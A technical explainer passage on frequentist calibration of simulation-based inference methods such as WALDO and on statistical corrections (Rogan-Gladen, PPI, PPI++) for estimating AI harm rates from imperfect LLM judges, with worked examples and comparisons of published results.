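The WALDO statistic is the Wald statistic with the prediction in place of the usual estimate and the conditional variance in place of the estimated variance. With several parameters, m(D) − θ0 becomes a vector, and the inverse of a covariance matrix replaces the division. As the observed dataset grows, the prior has less influence and the two statistics converge, but they can differ a lot in small datasets.

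A test built on a biased estimate can still give valid intervals, because coverage depends on the critical value, as the repaired Wald test for zero harmful answers showed. If the predictor's estimates are usually too low when θ is 4, they will also usually be too low on datasets simulated at θ = 4. This makes the critical value computed from those simulations larger, by enough to allow for the bias.

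The method needs three independent simulated samples, each made of pairs of a parameter value and a dataset. The first sample trains the predictor, and its parameter values can come from any prior. A regression of θ on D estimates m(D), and a regression of the squared errors on D estimates v(D). If researchers already have a network that outputs a posterior, they can instead use the mean and variance of draws from that posterior.

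The second sample supplies the critical values. Its parameter values are spread uniformly over the whole range, so that every region has simulations. For each pair, the computer calculates the statistic at the parameter value that generated the data, which shows how large τ gets when the hypothesis is true. Quantile regression then estimates the 95th percentile of τ as a function of θ. Ordinary regression fits an average by minimising squared errors, whereas quantile regression minimises the sum of absolute errors, weighted by 0.95 for points above the fitted curve and 0.05 for points below it. This sum is smallest when the total weights above and below the curve are equal, which happens when 5% of the points lie above it.

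Given real data, the computer inverts the tests over a fine grid of candidate values, using the fitted curve as the cutoff. A new dataset requires no retraining.

The third sample is used to check the coverage of the confidence sets. For each fresh pair, the procedure builds a confidence set and records whether it contains the parameter value that generated the data. A classifier fitted to these yes-or-no outcomes then estimates coverage as a function of θ. This can show where in the parameter range an interval fails, while most calibration checks report only a single average. The same check works for intervals from any other method, including credible regions and plain prediction intervals.

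### ACORE and LF2I

The second and third steps predate WALDO. Dalmasso, Izbicki and Lee (2020) introduced both in *Confidence Sets and Hypothesis Testing in a Likelihood-Free Inference Setting*, as part of a method called ACORE. Their statistic approximates the likelihood ratio, which compares how well θ0 explains the data with how well the best-fitting value does. They estimate it with a classifier trained to tell simulated data from a reference distribution. Earlier methods usually found critical values by Monte Carlo simulation, with a separate batch of datasets at every candidate value. ACORE uses the fact that critical values often change smoothly with θ, so a dataset simulated at θ = 2.01 also helps estimate the critical value at 2.00.

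Dalmasso, Masserano and colleagues (2021), in *Likelihood-Free Frequentist Inference*, extended the scheme to any test statistic and named the framework LF2I. One of their examples used an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred on θ and −θ, for which the standard large-sample cutoff fails. Intervals based on that cutoff fell short of their nominal 90% coverage with 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, except close to θ = 0 in the largest samples. Monte Carlo critical values, computed from 1,000 simulated datasets at each of 51 grid points, corrected the shortfall. Quantile regression did equally well with 1,000 datasets in total.

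The LF2I paper also separates errors in the critical values, which affect coverage, from errors in the statistic, which affect power and so the size of the confidence set. In the extreme case, WALDO's predictor ignores the data and always returns the same mean and variance. Then τ at any given θ0 is the same number in every dataset, its 95th percentile is that number, and the test never rejects. The confidence set is therefore the whole parameter range, which is valid but uninformative.

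WALDO's contribution is its statistic, which needs only the output of a predictor that a research group may already have. By contrast, ACORE requires maximising over the parameter space, and the related statistic in LF2I requires integrating over it.

### A normal example, worked through

The simplest case in the WALDO paper can be solved by hand. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The dataset is a single observation D, equal to θ plus standard normal noise Z. The usual formulas for normal distributions give m(D) = 2D/3 and v(D) = 2/3, so the predictor moves every observation a third of the way towards zero. Its error is

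m(D) − θ = (2/3)(Z − θ/2).

The 95% prediction interval is 2D/3 ± 1.60, and it contains θ when Z is within 2.40 of θ/2. At θ = 0, this happens 98% of the time. At θ = 4, Z must be between −0.40 and 4.40, which happens 66% of the time. At θ = 8, Z must exceed 1.60, and coverage is 5%.

Coverage averaged over the prior is exactly 95%, because Z − θ/2 has variance 1.5 when θ is drawn from the prior, and 2.40 is 1.96 standard deviations. Coverage at fixed θ drops below 95% once θ is more than about 1.5 from zero, which happens in 29% of draws from the prior. The worst failures, beyond ±4, barely affect the average because fewer than one draw in 200 falls there.

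Dividing the squared error by v(D) gives WALDO's statistic at the true value, τ = (2/3)(Z − θ/2)². Its 95th percentile is the critical value.

| True θ | Coverage of the prediction interval | WALDO critical value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 2.56 |
| 2 | 92% | 4.67 |
| 4 | 66% | 8.86 |
| 8 | 5% | 21.24 |

Inverting the same statistic with a cutoff of 3.84 everywhere gives the prediction interval. That cutoff is too high when θ0 is near zero and far too low when θ0 is 4 or more. The ordinary Wald statistic in this problem is (D − θ0)², for which 3.84 is correct at every θ0. The Wald interval therefore has 95% coverage at every θ, as the WALDO interval does, but the two intervals can look very different.

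| Observation D | Prediction interval | Wald interval | WALDO interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.60 to 1.60 | −1.96 to 1.96 | −1.65 to 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.07 to 4.27 | 2.04 to 5.96 | 1.17 to 5.64 |
| 8 | 3.73 to 6.93 | 6.04 to 9.96 | 3.18 to 9.64 |

The WALDO interval is 16% shorter than the Wald interval for an observation of 0, which agrees with the prior, but 65% longer for an observation of 8, which is far from the values common in training. Masserano and colleagues found the same pattern in the power of the tests. With a true value of 40, WALDO had more power than the Wald test when the prior was a narrow normal distribution around 40, and the same power when the prior was uniform from 35 to 45.

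The last row of the table also shows that a valid set can contain very implausible values. If θ were 4, an observation of 8 or more would occur about three times in 100,000, yet the WALDO interval for D = 8 includes 4. At θ0 = 4 the prediction is nearly always too low, so a high observation brings it closer to θ0. The test accepts observations from 2.36 to 9.64, so almost all of its false rejections come from low observations. Coverage at θ = 4 is still 95%. WALDO's intervals therefore remain valid under a badly chosen prior, but they can be much less informative than those from a simple alternative.

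### Experiments

The paper's first larger experiment is a standard benchmark in which a single two-dimensional observation comes from either a wide or a narrow normal distribution with the same unknown centre. The researchers trained a normalizing flow, a type of neural network that represents a probability distribution, on 100,000 simulated pairs, drawing the centres from a normal prior around the origin. The resulting 95% credible regions had roughly the right coverage when the centre was near the origin, but coverage was far too low elsewhere and fell to between 0 and 10% in places. WALDO used the mean and variance of the same estimated posteriors, plus 30,000 more simulations to estimate the critical values, and its coverage was close to 95% across the whole square of centre values. When the centre was near the origin, its regions were about as small as the credible regions.

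With a uniform prior, the credible regions were no longer pulled towards the origin, but the flow's approximation errors still made their coverage incorrect in parts of the square. WALDO also corrected for these errors, because the simulated statistics contain them too.

In the muon experiment, each dataset was one muon's trace in a calorimeter, a block of material divided into 51,200 cells that record deposited energy. The researchers split 886,716 simulated muons into about 200,000 for the critical values, about 24,000 for the final intervals and the coverage check, and the rest for training the predictors. They aimed for 68.3% coverage, which corresponds to one standard deviation and is customary in physics.

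Prediction intervals from a neural network had too much coverage at some energies and too little at others. At high energies the predictions were too low, because the detector's response there is strongly nonlinear. WALDO reached 68.3% coverage at all energies with any of three inputs: the total deposited energy, 28 summary features, or all the cells. Using all the cells gave the shortest intervals. These were also shorter on average than the prediction intervals from the same network, so correct coverage did not reduce precision in this case. Training the networks took about 40 hours on a graphics processor, and fitting the critical values added only about two minutes.

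A separate experiment compared quantile regression with Monte Carlo simulation at 1,000 parameter values, counting how many had coverage between 92% and 98%. Quantile regression needed several orders of magnitude fewer simulations to reach that range, both with one parameter and with ten. This is partly because Monte Carlo divides its simulations among the points. A total of 50,000 gives 50 datasets per point, and a 95th percentile estimated from 50 values is so noisy that the resulting coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The one-parameter comparison is slightly unfair to Monte Carlo, because tracing a smooth curve in one dimension doesn't require separate simulations at 1,000 points. That shortcut isn't available with ten parameters. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) still lists extra computation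 as a drawback of the Neyman construction.

### What the guarantee depends on

Masserano and colleagues describe WALDO's validity as "finite-sample", where the sample is the observed data, which can be a single observation. The proof still lets the number of simulations in the second sample go to infinity, and it assumes that the quantile regression converges to the true distribution of the statistic. A second theorem gives the rate at which the error rate approaches 5% if the regression's rate of convergence is known. Neither theorem specifies how many simulations are enough.

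In the normal example, if the regression estimated the critical value at θ = 4 as 7.1, which is 20% too low, coverage there would fall from 95% to 90%.

Harm rates would be difficult for the regression because there would be very little data for estimating critical values at the low rates where safety evaluations need them. If the second sample has 30,000 evaluations with true rates spread uniformly from 0 to 100%, only about 300 have rates below 1%, and about 15 of those have statistics above the 95th percentile. The method only requires the simulated rates to cover the whole range, so an evaluator could draw many more of them at the low end.

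A further problem is that the theorem assumes a continuous statistic, but a count of harmful answers takes only whole values, so the exact critical value jumps as θ changes. A regression that smooths over these jumps will underestimate the critical value on one side of each.

The coverage check on the third sample would catch many such failures, but it is also a regression, so it can average a narrow dip in coverage with the good coverage on either side. Its precision also depends on the number of simulations. In the LF2I paper, Dalmasso and colleagues tested their critical values on normal data with up to 100 dimensions and found 88% to 91% coverage against a target of 90%. Each figure came from 100 repetitions and had a standard error of about 3 points, so the experiment could rule out a serious failure but not a modest one.

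The most serious limitation is the simulator, because all three samples come from it. If it misrepresents the real process, the critical values fit the simulated process instead of the real one, and the coverage check doesn't reveal the error. In the running example, the true harm rate is 1% and the real judge flags 1.34% of answers. If the simulator assumed a perfect judge, the coverage check would show about 95%, but the intervals would contain the true rate only about 60% of the time. Masserano and colleagues say that the method needs a fast and faithful simulator. Particle physics is one of the few fields with simulators that decades of experiments have tested.

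### Later work on the critical values

Since 2023, researchers have mostly tried to make the critical values more reliable. Cabezas, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Calibration of Statistical Confidence Sets*, object that quantile regression has no guarantee for a finite number of simulations. Their method, TRUST, uses a regression tree to divide the parameter space into cells within which the statistic behaves similarly. The critical value for each cell is a percentile slightly above the 95th of the simulated statistics in it. If the true parameter is drawn at random from the same distribution as the simulated parameters in its cell, its statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the simulated ones. Coverage is therefore at least 95% with any number of simulations, by the same argument as in conformal prediction.

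However, the guarantee holds only on average over the cell. Suppose a cell in the normal example ran from θ = 0 to θ = 4, with simulations spread evenly over it. A single critical value of about 5.6 would give 95% coverage on average across the cell, but 99.6% at θ = 0 and 82% at θ = 4. Smaller cells reduce this problem but contain fewer simulations each. Coverage at every fixed θ again requires the number of simulations to go to infinity.

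TRUST's more practical contribution may be its measure of how uncertain a critical value is. The number of simulated statistics in a cell that fall below the true critical value is approximately binomial, so two of the sorted statistics can serve as the endpoints of a confidence interval for that value. Candidate parameter values are then clearly inside the confidence set, clearly outside it, or undetermined. If many are undetermined, the user needs more simulations.

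*RECAP* (Tang and Allen, 2026) points out a weakness in how TRUST draws its cells. The tree splits where the average of the statistic changes, but the critical value depends on the statistic's upper tail. The paper gives a regression model for counts in which the average of a natural statistic is the same at every parameter value while its distribution changes, so a tree based only on averages has nothing to split on. RECAP pools simulations from parameter values at which the statistic has a similar distribution, even if the values are far apart. In one example, the unknown is a matrix with 400 entries, but the distribution of the statistic depends on only two numbers computed from it.

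They also prove a bound for a finite number of simulations at a fixed θ. Coverage is at least 1 − α − Δ(θ), where Δ(θ) is the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of the pooled statistics and that of the statistic at θ. This is more informative than a limiting result, although Δ(θ) is unknown. In the matrix example, RECAP came much closer to the 90% target than TRUST's forest version or LF2I-style quantile regression. That advantage comes from having many parameters. A judge-scored evaluation has only three (θ, s and f), so careful quantile regression may well be good enough there.

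### Nuisance parameters

Two of those three are nuisance parameters, which the basic version of WALDO doesn't address. To guarantee coverage, a test of θ0 has to use the largest critical value over all possible values of the nuisance parameters. Dalmasso and colleagues note in the LF2I paper that this search becomes unwieldy when there are many of them. Their shortcut for ACORE is to find the nuisance values that best fit the data for each θ0 and calibrate only there. This often works well, but they say it does not always control the error rate. Cabezas and colleagues reduce the computation needed for the full search. Their estimated critical value is constant within each cell, so the search only has to compare a finite number of cells.

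The alternative is to build a joint confidence set for all the parameters and then project it onto θ, keeping every value of θ that appears in the set. The projection contains the true θ whenever the joint set contains the true parameter values, so its coverage is at least that of the joint set. The *PHYSTAT Informal Review* (2024), a survey of how physicists handle nuisance parameters, warns that the projected sets can be large.

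### Calibration on real data

Carzon and colleagues, who include several of WALDO's developers, propose a method called FreB that uses the height of the estimated posterior at θ0 instead of a distance from the posterior mean. This helps when the posterior is lopsided or has several peaks, because a mean and a variance then describe it badly. They prove that the resulting sets have the smallest average size of any valid sets if the training examples have the same distribution of parameters as the targets and the model of the data is correct.

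They also specify that only the calibration data have to come from the same process as the targets, meaning that a given θ produces data in the same way in both. The calibration data also have to cover the relevant range of θ, but the mix of values can differ. The training data may come from a poor simulator or an unrepresentative survey.

One of their case studies shows how a change in the mix affects uncorrected regions. They trained a network on simulated gamma rays from the Crab Nebula and used it to reconstruct gamma rays from other sources. Its 90% credible regions covered the truth 86% of the time for the Crab Nebula, 81% for a distant galaxy and 73% for a hypothetical dark-matter signal, which has more of the high energies that were rare in training. After calibration, coverage was about 90% for all three.

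In another case study, the researchers trained a network on data from real stars, mainly giants. Its 90% regions almost never contained the true properties of smaller stars like the Sun. The researchers had held back labelled examples of those smaller stars to imitate a follow-up survey. Calibrating on these examples restored coverage, with wider regions where labels were scarce. Real labelled data can therefore replace a simulator if there are enough of them across the whole range.

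### Predictors and judges

The predictor in WALDO and the judge in a safety evaluation are both trained models whose outputs are used to compute an interval. The predictor estimates a parameter θ from the whole dataset D. For a muon, D is one trace and θ is that muon's energy. For a safety evaluation, D would be all the labels on the test set and θ the harm rate of the model being evaluated. The judge labels one answer at a time and doesn't estimate θ.

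Carzon and colleagues similarly distinguish WALDO from prediction-powered inference, which combines a small labelled sample with many unlabelled cases. Prediction-powered inference estimates a population quantity, such as a rate, while WALDO in their applications estimates a separate parameter for each object. *Classification under Nuisance Parameters and Generalized Label Shift in Likelihood-Free Inference* (2024) is closer to a judge's task because it concerns the class of a single item. It presents a method for constructing sets of possible labels that are meant to stay valid when the mix of classes and the nuisance parameters differ from those in training. Reliable label sets for each answer would still not give an interval for θ, for the same reason that conformal intervals for single scores do not.

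A predictor's errors are part of the test statistic, and the simulations pass through the same predictor, so the critical values allow for those errors without anyone having to measure them. A worse predictor usually means a wider interval. A judge's errors instead affect the data, so an evaluator needs to know s and f to simulate the flags at a given θ, and wrong values shift the interval away from the true rate. WALDO could be applied to a judge's counts only by treating s and f as unknown parameters.

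WALDO's developers could generate 200,000 muons of known energy to set their critical values. Evaluators have no comparable source of answers with known labels, and the running example has only 523 labelled answers. A language model can write as many harmful and harmless answers as evaluators want, but a person still has to decide which are which.

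## Wald-type intervals that correct for the judge's errors

If an evaluator knew s and f exactly, correcting the flagged rate would take one line of algebra. The equation p = f + Jθ rearranges to

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. The evaluator puts the observed flagged rate and the calibration estimates of s and f into the formula. In the running example this gives (1.52% − 0.50%) / 0.839, or 1.2%. The subtraction removes the expected false alarms, and the division corrects for the harmful answers the judge missed. If the observed flagged rate is lower than the estimated f, the formula gives a negative number, and Lee and colleagues report zero instead.

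### The delta-method variance

All three inputs are estimates, so the error in each of them carries over into θ̂. The delta method approximates the combined effect by replacing the formula with its tangent at the estimated values. A small error in an input then changes θ̂ by that error times a fixed multiplier, which is the partial derivative:

∂θ/∂p = 1/J,  ∂θ/∂f = −(1 − θ)/J,  ∂θ/∂s = −θ/J.

When harm is rare, θ is close to 0, so an error in f has nearly its full effect and an error in s has almost none. The three samples are independent, so their variances add once each is multiplied by the square of its multiplier. With n test answers, m₀ harmless calibration answers and m₁ harmful ones,

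Var(θ̂) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / J².

In the running example, the standard error is 0.49 percentage points. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.3% to 2.2%. The three samples contribute very unequally to its width.

| Sample | Answers | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 3,300 | 27% |
| Calibration set, harmless | 401 | 72% |
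| Calibration set, harmful | 122 | 1% |

Running the judge on more test answers takes little work but would not help much. Even an unlimited test set would lower the standard error only to 0.42 points, whereas labelling another 1,200 harmless answers would lower it to 0.33.

The method's main weakness is the division by J². *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when the estimated J is small, the correction becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply. With a J of 0.2, any sampling error in the numerator p − f becomes five times as large in the estimate.

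### Added counts and the split of human labels

The plain formula has the old problem of the Wald interval, since an observed rate of zero has an estimated variance of zero. Lee and colleagues therefore adopt an adjustment that Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel proposed in 2014 for estimates of disease prevalence. For a 95% interval, it adds 3.84 imaginary answers to the test set, half of them flagged. It also adds two imaginary answers to each calibration group, one flagged and one not. The evaluator then applies the variance formula to the adjusted rates and sample sizes. The centre of the interval also moves by

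2z² [θ s(1 − s)/m₁ − (1 − θ) f(1 − f)/m₀],

where z is 1.96 and all quantities are the adjusted ones.

In the running example, this shift is less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but the added counts raise the estimate of f to 0.74%, as a flat prior did, and lower the estimated harm rate to 1.0%. The interval now runs from 0 (the formula gives −0.1%) to 2.1%. It includes zero, unlike the plain interval, mainly because we added one imaginary false alarm. A claim that the model sometimes gives harmful answers shouldn't depend on that addition, so we can't settle it with these data and this method.

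Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of human labels between harmless and harmful answers. The variance has the form A/m₀ + B/m₁, plus a term for the test set, and for a fixed total it is smallest when m₀/m₁ = √(A/B). If the judge is fairly accurate, this is approximately

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) √[f/(1 − s)].

For the running example, the ratio is about 11.6, so 523 labels would go to 482 harmless and 41 harmful answers. The standard error would be 0.46 points, compared with 0.57 for an equal split. The actual split of 401 and 122 was fairly good.

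The rule needs rough values of s and f, and Lee and colleagues suggest getting them from a pilot with about ten answers of each kind. Ten harmless answers are too few to estimate a false positive rate near 0.5% well, but the standard error changes little when the split between harmless and harmful answers is somewhat off the optimum. If the pilot produced no false positives and two misses, the rule (with one flagged and one unflagged answer added to each group) would choose 509 harmless and 14 harmful answers, and the standard error would still be about 0.47 points.

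### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct the judge doesn't involve s and f at all. Suppose the evaluators send a random sample of m answers, drawn from the same distribution as the test set, to human labellers. Write Y = 1 if the human label is harmful and Ŷ = 1 if the judge flags the answer. The difference Ŷ − Y is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 when they agree. Its average over the m answers estimates how much the judge overstates harm, and the evaluator subtracts it from the flagged rate on the test set:

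θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ).

This is prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for a wider class of problems. Its estimate is unbiased at any sample size because the flagged rate has expected value p and the average error has expected value p − θ, so their difference has expected value θ.

That argument makes no assumption about how the judge errs. Even if the judge misses most harmful answers in Portuguese and flags every mention of chemistry, the human-labelled answers contain those cases in the right proportions on average, because they are a random sample.

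The variance is also simple, because the two samples are independent. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give it as

Var(θ̂) = p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − θ)f + θ(1 − s) − (p − θ)²]/m.

The bracketed expression is the variance of Ŷ − Y. Its first two terms add up to the probability that the judge and the human disagree. Because J doesn't appear in a denominator, a poor judge makes the estimate noisy but can't make its variance grow without bound.

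The running example's calibration set is not a random sample. Its average error is (105 − 122)/523, or −3.3%, and subtracting that from the raw rate would give a harm rate of 4.8%. Rogan-Gladen can still be used with such a calibration set because it relies only on the judge's error rates among harmful answers and among harmless ones. Changes in the test answers after calibration also affect the estimators differently.

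Chen and colleagues prove that when the calibration set is a random sample, PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan-Gladen for every imperfect judge that is better than chance. Rogan-Gladen has the larger variance because it uses the human labels only to estimate s and f. A random calibration set contains harmful answers at roughly the true rate, so its labels also provide a direct estimate of θ, which Rogan-Gladen ignores.

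### The weight λ in PPI++

PPI gives the judge's labels full weight, which is a mistake if they are poor. One dataset in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) has 4,000 conference papers. Human labels were positive for 28% of them and an automated reviewer's labels for 50%, and the correlation between the two sets was 0.11. The variance of Ŷ − Y is therefore about twice the variance of Y. Even with unlimited judge labels, an evaluator using PPI would need about twice as many human labels as one who ignored the judge to get an interval of the same width.

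PPI++, a refinement by Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic, adds a weight λ:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(p̂_test − p̂_cal).

Here Ȳ is the share of harmful answers among the human labels, and the bracket is the judge's flagged rate on the test set minus its flagged rate on the calibration set. If the judge flags a smaller share of the calibration answers than of the test answers, the calibration sample probably contains too few harmful answers by chance, and the second term raises the estimate. Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives PPI. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, because both flagged rates have the same expected value. In practice evaluators estimate λ from the same data, so the estimate is only approximately unbiased.

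Chen and colleagues derive the weight with the smallest variance:

λ* = [n/(n + m)] × θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)].

Substituting it gives

Var(θ̂) = [θ(1 − θ)/m] × [1 − ρ² n/(n + m)],

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. The factor θ(1 − θ)/m is the variance of the human labels alone, so the judge can remove at most a fraction ρ² of it.

To compare the methods on the running example, suppose that the 523 human labels had gone to randomly chosen answers and that θ, s and f equal their estimates.

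| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.49 |
| Human labels only | 0.48 |
| PPI | 0.42 |
| PPI++ with the best λ (0.58) | 0.34 |

Using Rogan-Gladen here is slightly worse than ignoring the judge's 3,300 labels and using only the 523 human labels. PPI++ uses both sets and is about as precise as 1,020 human labels alone would be. Its variance equals that of the best weighted average of the human-only and Rogan-Gladen estimates. Chen and colleagues show that with random labelling and yes-or-no scores, no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

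Rogan-Gladen still has a practical advantage over PPI, which needs new human labels for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that the Rogan-Gladen calibration describes the judge, so evaluators can in principle reuse it for several models if the judge errs in the same way on each.

### Maximum likelihood with bounds on the judge

Maximum likelihood estimates θ, s and f by finding the values that make the observed counts most probable. A randomly chosen human-labelled answer is harmful and flagged with probability θs, and harmful and missed with probability θ(1 − s). The two harmless cases are similar. A test answer is flagged with probability p. Multiplying these probabilities over all the answers gives the likelihood, which a computer maximises. In large samples, the resulting estimate is as precise as the one from PPI++.

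An evaluator may know something about the judge beforehand, for instance that its false positive rate is below 1%. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* proposes maximising the likelihood only over values of s and f within such known bounds. The later version of this work, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), instead sets the bounds from the human labels, using a 75% credible interval for each error rate with a flat prior.

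Shen and colleagues analyse the extreme case in which the evaluator fixes s and f at single values. If the values are right, the variance is

[θ(1 − θ)/m] / [1 + (n/m)ρ²].

For the running example with random labels, the standard error would fall from 0.34 to 0.22 points. If the values used for s and f are wrong, the estimate is biased, and larger samples don't reduce the bias. An error in f produces (1 − θ)/θ times as much bias as an equal error in s, or about 82 times as much when θ is 1.2%. Setting f too low by 0.2 points would raise the estimated harm rate by about 0.18 points, while setting s too low by 10 points would raise it by only 0.11.

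Their main measure of success is mean squared error, the variance plus the squared bias. In the running example, fixing s and f reduces this error if s is right and the assumed f is within about 0.28 points of the truth. The estimate of f from the 401 harmless calibration answers has a standard error of 0.35 points, so the evaluator would need better information about f from another source.

A method can also have a low mean squared error but poor coverage. If f is off by exactly 0.28 points, the constrained and unconstrained estimates have equal mean squared errors. But the constrained interval uses the smaller standard error and doesn't account for the bias, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 79% of the time.

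Bounds set from the data are less restrictive because they widen when labels are scarce. In tests on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from the model Alpaca-7B, they reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and fitted each group separately reduced the error by more than 30% when labels were few.

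These gains are useful for a point estimate, but there is less support for an interval. Two independent 75% intervals both contain their targets only about 56% of the time, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover bounds estimated from the same labels used in the likelihood.

### Coverage experiments

Lee and colleagues tested the adjusted Rogan-Gladen interval in a simulation with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers (100 correct and 100 incorrect). The judge, also used in their earlier illustration, had s = 0.7 and f = 0.1 with "incorrect" as the positive label. They simulated 10,000 datasets at each of 21 true rates from 0 to 100%. Intervals around the raw rate had almost no coverage except at a few true rates near the point where the two kinds of error cancel. Coverage of the adjusted intervals stayed close to 95% at every rate, including with other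 judges and with 500 calibration answers.

The 21 rates were five percentage points apart, so none lay between 0 and 5%, where the running example and most harm rates lie. The false positive rates also ranged from 10% to 30%, high enough for 100 harmless answers to contain several false alarms.

They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers and choose the better one. They estimated each model's win rate, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In 100 random splits with 10% of the votes for calibration, the intervals for six models covered the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

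Correcting each rate did not always improve the comparison between models. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw rates never put the six models in the right order, and the corrected rates did so in 37% of the splits. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw rates ordered the models correctly in 86% of the splits and the corrected rates in 46%, because estimating s and f separately for each model added noise. When 40% of the votes were used for calibration, the corrected rates gave the right order more often than the raw rates (75% versus 61%).

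Chen and colleagues directly compared the methods on newer Chatbot Arena votes. They matched Claude Opus 4 against three opponents, with 414 to 494 votes for each, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each of 1,000 random splits, they kept 10% of the votes (41 to 49) as human labels. The intervals had a nominal coverage of 90%.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
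| Raw judge rate | from 0% to nearly 100% | not comparable |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |
| PPI | slightly above 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | close to 90% | 0.27–0.30 |

The raw rate's coverage was extreme partly because each judge scored 90% of the same votes in every split. The raw rate therefore barely changed between splits, and its interval contained the true win rate in nearly all of them or almost none. Coverage was 0% for GPT-4o-mini with one opponent and for both judges with another.

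A Rogan-Gladen interval that spans 76 to 96 points of a 100-point scale is useless, whatever its coverage. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and s and f were estimated from only about 20 to 25 human labels of each kind. The better methods didn't help much either. At a win rate near 50%, the ordinary 90% interval from 41 to 49 human labels alone is 24 to 26 points wide. The PPI++ intervals were no narrower, although in theory they should have been slightly narrower.

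A stronger judge did improve precision on a safety benchmark. R-Judge has 568 records of AI agents at work, which experts have labelled safe or unsafe. GLIDE's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a PPI software library, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge called 65.5% of the records unsafe and the experts 52.5%, and the correlation between their labels was 0.59. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers revealed 100 randomly chosen expert labels. The interval around the judge's raw rate missed the experts' rate by about ten points every time. The corrected 90% intervals had the right coverage and, according to *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), were 16% to 20% narrower than intervals from the expert labels alone. The PPI++ variance formula predicts a reduction of about 16% at that correlation. The best version sampled labels separately within each of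 five application areas, and its intervals from 100 labels were as narrow as those from 157 expert labels alone.

### When the judge is worth having

Human labels are necessary for all of these corrections, so an evaluator could simply use them to estimate the harm rate and skip the judge. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which Rogan-Gladen does better. Suppose the human labels are a large random sample and the judge can label unlimited test answers. Then Rogan-Gladen has the smaller variance when

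θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ) f(1 − f) + θ s(1 − s)] / J².

The left side is the variance of a single human label. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the condition holds when the true rate is within a range centred on 50%.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Lowest true rate at which the judge helps |
|---|---|
| 85% | none |
| 90% | 17% |
| 95% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% |

For a good judge, the break-even rate is close to its false positive rate. Measuring a harm rate of one in a thousand this way therefore requires a judge that wrongly flags fewer than about one in a thousand harmless answers. Current judges fall well short of that on hard tasks. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, and none met the condition for any win rate. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

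These figures assume very large samples. Lee and colleagues also give a version for a limited number of human labels, but at a true rate of 1% and 95% confidence, it applies only with more than 18,000 labels. With unlimited test answers, the judge in the running example would break even at a harm rate of 0.87%, below the estimated 1.2%. It did worse than the human labels in the earlier comparison because it had only 3,300 test answers. It would need about 4,000 to match them at a harm rate of 1.2%.

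Deliberately choosing 482 harmless and 41 harmful answers for calibration gave a standard error of 0.46 points, slightly lower than with human labels alone. But at a harm rate of 1.2%, finding 41 harmful answers by labelling random ones would take about 3,400 labels. The harmful answers would therefore have to come from another model or from deliberate attacks, and the judge's error rates may be different on those.

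PPI++ makes the choice less stark, because it can give a poor judge a small weight. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) has data from real judges that can be used to compare the methods. Human labellers found 48 harmful answers among 1,040 that Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave under an automated attack, a rate of 4.6%. The study counted how many of the 48 each judge missed and how many of the other 992 it flagged. From those counts, the formulas above give each method's standard error relative to the standard error from human labels alone, assuming that the answers for human labelling are chosen at random and that the supply of test answers is unlimited.

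| Judge | Misses | False alarms | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Matching of key phrases | 7 | 27 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 1.12 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 4.7 | 1.32 | 0.98 |

The HarmBench classifier misses nearly half of the harmful answers. By the condition above, Rogan-Gladen with this judge wouldn't beat human labels at any true rate, but PPI++ can use it to reduce the standard error by a quarter. OpenAI's moderation tool is nearly worthless for this purpose. Its raw rate of 5.6% is closer to the human figure than Llama Guard's 6.3% because its 35 misses and 45 false alarms almost cancel. An evaluator who compared only the overall rates would wrongly prefer it to Llama Guard.

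The gains shrink as harm becomes rarer, even with PPI++, because false alarms eventually outnumber real harms among the flagged items and ρ² falls. At a true rate of 0.5%, Llama Guard 3 would reduce the standard error by only 9% if its error rates stayed the same.

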